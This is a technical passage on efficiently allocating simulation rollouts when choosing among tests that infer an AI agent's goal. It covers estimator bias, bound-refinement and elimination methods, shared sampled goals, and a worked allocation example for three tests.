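The saving in total computation was much smaller. With equal budgets, the adaptive method spent 6.6 seconds per demonstration on scoring and the plain one spent 6.2, but sampling the plausible rewards took about 20 seconds in both cases. Halving the scoring budget would therefore save only about a tenth of the total time. In their 2025 experiments, Bajgar and colleagues went back to plain Monte Carlo scoring.

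The method also assumes that $\mu_s$ equals the true EIG, so it treats every simulated gain as an unbiased estimate. But the average in each denominator includes the reward that generated the trajectory, which makes the score a contrastive lower bound. With 20 sampled rewards, the score can't exceed $\ln 20$, or about 3.0 nats. More trajectories reduce $\hat\sigma_s$ but not the bound's downward bias.

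The bias can change which test the method selects. In the example with 100 goals, one test always reveals which half of the list contains the goal, and a better test reveals the exact goal in 20% of runs. With 20 sampled goals, their scores average 0.67 and 0.57 nats, although the true values are 0.69 and 0.92. As the tester adds trajectories, the method would usually assign more and more confidence to the worse test. To avoid this, the tester has to add sampled goals too.

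Adaptive sampling adds a smaller bias. A test whose first rollouts score low by chance gets few more, so its low average tends to stay uncorrected. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (2026) shows that this pushes sample averages downward, and that the effect is far smaller for the best arm (here, the best test) if no other arm ties with it. The bias matters little for choosing a test, but a tester shouldn't report the losing tests' averages as unbiased estimates.

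### Refining bounds until the choice is good enough

Zheng and colleagues designed their 2020 method around both biased scores and shared costs. It keeps a lower bound $l_a$ and an upper bound $u_a$ for each test $a$, using the left-in and left-out averages. They turn the limit on lost information from the last section into a guarantee by reversing its sign,

$$g_a = l_a - \max_{b \ne a} u_b,$$

so a guarantee of −0.05 means that the choice loses at most 0.05 nats. They also offer a version for relative loss, which divides $l_a$ by the highest rival upper bound.

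The procedure is:

1. Compute loose bounds for every test from a few samples.
2. Find the test with the best guarantee, $g^* = \max_a g_a$.
3. Stop if $g^*$ has reached the target or the budget has run out.
4. Otherwise, predict how much further sampling of each test would improve $g^*$, and divide by its cost.
5. Add samples to the test with the highest ratio, update its bounds and return to step 2.

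A test's guarantee improves only when its own lower bound rises or the highest upper bound among its rivals falls. Tests whose upper bounds are already low get no more samples. To predict an improvement, the method assumes that the gap between a test's bounds will shrink by about the same fraction as in recent updates. It also replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation, because a small change to a test just behind the leader would otherwise appear to have no effect on $g^*$.

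The cost of adding $\eta$ samples to test $a$, for a new total of $N$, is

$$c_a = \eta\,c_p\,\mathbf{1}[N \ge S] + \eta\,c_y + d_0 + d_1 N + d_2 N^2.$$

Here $S$ is the number of goals sampled so far, $c_p$ is the compute needed to sample another goal, and $c_y$ is the compute needed to simulate an outcome. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[N \ge S]$ is 1 when the test needs new goals and 0 when it can reuse goals from other tests. The last term is quadratic because the bounds compare every outcome with every goal. For agents, $c_p$ would include the compute for the policy if all the tests can share it. A tester can estimate the constants by timing the code.

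Zheng and colleagues compared this rule with two standard best-arm methods. *Action elimination* refines every test whose upper bound is above the highest lower bound, since any of these could still be the best. *LUCB* (lower upper confidence bound) refines only the current choice and whichever other test has the highest upper bound. They ran all three methods with the same bounds and targets on the networks with 100 candidate measurements.

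At every target, the new rule used no more computation than either alternative. The computation needed to sample the hidden variables explains much of the difference between the methods. Action elimination did well when each of these samples took 100 times as much computation as a simulated outcome, because it used each sample on many tests before drawing another. When sampling took little computation, LUCB did well because it could concentrate on two tests. The new rule did well in both cases. Its advantage was largest when many measurements were highly informative and disappeared when most were nearly useless, because loose bounds were then enough for all three methods.

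For every method, the cost rose steeply as the target approached a loss of zero.

Another test of the method involved tracking three moving objects that repeatedly came close enough to be confused, which left 24 possible ways to match the paths. Each question asked a fallible annotator whether two sensor readings came from the same object. Sampling possible paths took 2,000 times as long as simulating an answer with one processor chain, and 125 times as long with 16 chains in parallel. With targets of −0.05 and −0.01, the new rule and action elimination often stopped well below the maximum budget of 400. They still resolved the confusion about as well as a method that ranked questions by the lower bound and always used the full budget. The new rule took less time than action elimination with parallel chains, and about the same time with one chain. More than half the questions needed no refinement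 after their first loose bounds.

This evidence supports the stopping rule more than it supports the choices. With a fixed budget, ranking by the lower bound did about as well as the new method. One reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published the paper, called this a pity but still favoured acceptance. Another objected that the bounds hold only on average, so their reliability is unclear when the sample is small. This is a serious problem for a tester because, with 50 shared samples, test A's two bounds are typically 0.013 nats apart, but their common standard error is 0.093.

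### Comparing tests on the same sampled goals

Using the same sampled goals for both tests is a form of common random numbers. A small example shows how many rollouts this saves. Suppose half of all goals produce distinctive behaviour. These goals score an average of 0.9 nats in test 1 and 0.8 in test 2, while the others average 0.3 and 0.2, so test 1 is better by 0.1 nats for every goal. Suppose also that the agent's random actions add independent noise with a variance of 0.09 to each rollout's score.

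If the tester draws separate goals for the two tests, the differences between goals add $2 \times 0.09 = 0.18$ to the variance of the comparison, and the random actions add another 0.18. Using the same goals in both tests removes the first 0.18. The table shows the sampling needed to estimate the difference with a standard error of 0.05 nats.

| Goals in the two tests | Rollouts per goal and test | Goals to draw | Total rollouts |
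|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 1 | 288 | 288 |
| Same | 1 | 72 | 144 |
| Separate | 10 | 160 | 1,600 |
| Same | 10 | 8 | 160 |

Sharing goals halves the number of rollouts when each goal gets one per test. With ten per test, the tester needs slightly more rollouts but only eight policies instead of 72, which is worthwhile if policies are expensive. (With a short list of goals and equal numbers of rollouts for each, every test already uses the same goals, so there is nothing more to gain from sharing them.)

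In *Covariance Adaptive Best Arm Identification*, Saad, Blanchard and Verzelen (2023) work out what this does to the cost of ruling out a test. When the scores lie between 0 and 1, the number of joint samples needed to rule out test $i$ is, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\min_{j}\left(\frac{s_{ij}^2}{\Delta_{ij}^2} + \frac{1}{\Delta_{ij}}\right),$$

where $\Delta_{ij}$ is the amount by which test $j$'s average score exceeds test $i$'s, and $s_{ij}^2$ is the variance of the difference between their scores on the same sampled goals. This variance replaces the separate variances of the two tests. The minimum covers every better test, so a similar level that is only slightly better may rule out a test sooner than the best level can. For this reason, their method keeps sampling eliminated tests for a while.

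The method of Saad and colleagues guarantees that its final choice is right with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided the scores are unbiased and bounded. Trajectory scoring with $K$ equally likely goals meets these conditions, because the divergence of the updated beliefs from the prior is between 0 and $\log K$. But the method is very conservative. It would take about 390 rounds to separate tests A and B at 95% confidence, even though one rollout gives their exact EIG under that score.

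### Dropping tests as the sample grows

Dinkel and colleagues combine shared samples with elimination. Their problems involve slow physical simulations, so they measure cost in simulator runs. For each round:

1. Draw eight new parameter values and run the simulator on them for every surviving design.
2. Score each value with the left-out estimator, using all the values drawn so far as inner samples and averaging over 100 draws of the measurement noise.
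3. Make the design with the highest average score the leader.
4. For every other design, subtract its scores from the leader's, one parameter value at a time.
5. Estimate the probability that the leader is really better by *bootstrapping*: pick the same number of differences at random, with repeats allowed, take their average, and do this 100,000 times. The share of averages above zero is the estimate.
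6. Drop a design once this share has exceeded 99% in three consecutive rounds.

The process stops when one design remains. Each new parameter value also becomes an inner sample for all the others, so more sampling reduces both noise and bias. In Bajgar and colleagues' method, extra trajectories reduce only the noise.

The table shows how often the method chose the best design in 1,000 runs. For the metal specimen, the "best" design is the one that ranked first with 1,000 samples.

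| Problem | Designs | Generating sample left out | Generating sample left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known answer, 100 unknowns | 10 | 100% | 99.8% |
| Blood-sampling times | 15 | 100% | 100% |
| Ventilated lung | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Metal specimen | 12 | 100% | 99% |

Dinkel and colleagues compared this with giving every design the same number of simulations. On the problem with a known answer, the full method reached perfect accuracy with about a hundredth as many simulations as equal shares with the left-in estimator. The reduction was more than tenfold for blood sampling and about a hundredfold for the lung model. These reductions reflect both elimination and a better estimator, and for the lung model also the switch to common samples. The metal specimen better shows the effect of elimination alone, because both methods used the left-out estimator and common samples. Equal shares needed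 about 2.5 times as many simulations as elimination there.

With the default settings, the method can drop the better test when an agent rarely produces informative runs. Suppose one test always provides 0.69 nats, while another provides 13.8 nats in 6% of runs and nothing in the others, an average of 0.83. If each sample is a single rollout, the first 24 samples have a 23% chance of containing no informative run of the better test. Every difference then favours the worse test, so the bootstrap confidence is 100% in all three rounds and the method drops the better test. A larger first batch reduces this risk. Dinkel and colleagues found that larger batches and stricter thresholds generally improved accuracy but required more computation.

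The method may also run for a very long time when two designs are equally or nearly equally good, before one of them happens to lose three rounds in a row. A target like the one in Zheng and colleagues' method would let it stop sooner.

### When the policy can only be sampled

A tester who can only run the policies can still use the same goals for every test and concentrate rollouts on the leading tests. They can't compute the left-in and left-out bounds, which require the probability of each outcome under every goal. Averaging over 100 noise draws also becomes slow, because redrawing an agent's random actions means running another rollout. In Dinkel and colleagues' problems, the noise comes after the slow simulation, so redrawing it takes almost no computation.

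The plug-in estimate and a goal classifier's score on new rollouts can replace the missing pair of bounds. If both use the same recorded outcome, with a fixed number of rollouts per listed goal, the plug-in estimate is on average an upper bound on that outcome's EIG and the classifier's score is a lower bound. Zheng and colleagues' rule can use this pair because it works with any bounds that more computation can tighten. For whole trajectories, where the plug-in estimate is useless, $\log K$ can be the upper bound.

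The bootstrap also works with a fixed classifier, since the classifier's score is an average over new rollouts. The tester can average the scores for each goal and then compare tests goal by goal. But a plug-in estimate comes from a whole table of counts and doesn't split into one score per rollout, so the tester would have to resample the rollouts and rebuild the table each time.

### An allocation for tests A, B and C

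Suppose the policies are readable, and a tester uses the left-in and left-out bounds to choose among tests A, B and C. To allow for noise, the tester subtracts three standard errors from each lower bound and adds three to each upper bound. The tester starts with 50 rollouts of each test, then gives each further batch of 50 to the test that would improve the guarantee most. The table shows what happens if every estimate equals its average value.

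| Rollouts for A, B, C | Range for A (nats) | Range for B (nats) | Most that choosing A could lose (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 50, 50 | 0.082 to 0.654 | 0 to 0.249 | 0.167 |
| 100, 50, 50 | 0.167 to 0.569 | 0 to 0.249 | 0.082 |
| 100, 100, 50 | 0.167 to 0.569 | 0 to 0.200 | 0.032 |
| 150, 100, 50 | 0.204 to 0.532 | 0 to 0.200 | 0 |

Test C scores exactly zero on every rollout, so it needs no more rollouts after the first batch. The second batch goes to A because it would raise A's lower bound by 0.085 nats, whereas giving it to B would lower B's upper bound by 0.049. Another batch for A would then raise its lower bound by only 0.037, so B gets the next one. The tester stops after 300 rollouts, when A's lower bound is above B's upper bound. A tester willing to lose 0.05 nats could stop after 250.

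Equal shares would need 124 rollouts per test, or 372 in total, so the saving is modest with three tests. It grows with the number of poor tests. With 198 tests like C instead of one, equal shares would take 24,800 rollouts and this method 10,150. Most of the 10,150 would go to the first batch, so starting with 20 rollouts per test instead of 50 would reduce the total to about 4,200.

The margin of three standard errors has to be wide enough that the bounds are likely to hold across repeated checks. If the averages are roughly normal, each bound fails about 0.13% of the time, so the chance that at least one of the ten noisy bounds in this example fails is at most 1.4%. With 200 noisy tests, the first batch alone would have 400 bounds, and at least one might well fail. A margin of four standard errors would reduce that chance to about 1.3%, but would take nearly 1.8 times as many rollouts.

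Separate ranges for A and B are also more cautious than necessary, because they allow for the worst error in both at once. A range of three standard errors around the difference between the scores would separate the tests after about 65 rollouts each, or 130 in total instead of 250.

If the list also contained an exact copy of test A, no number of rollouts would show that one was better than the other. With separate ranges, guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.05 nats would take about 6,300 rollouts for each copy, compared with about 400 for a loss of at most 0.2. The tester therefore needs a limit on total rollouts as well as a target loss, and can run either copy when the limit is reached.
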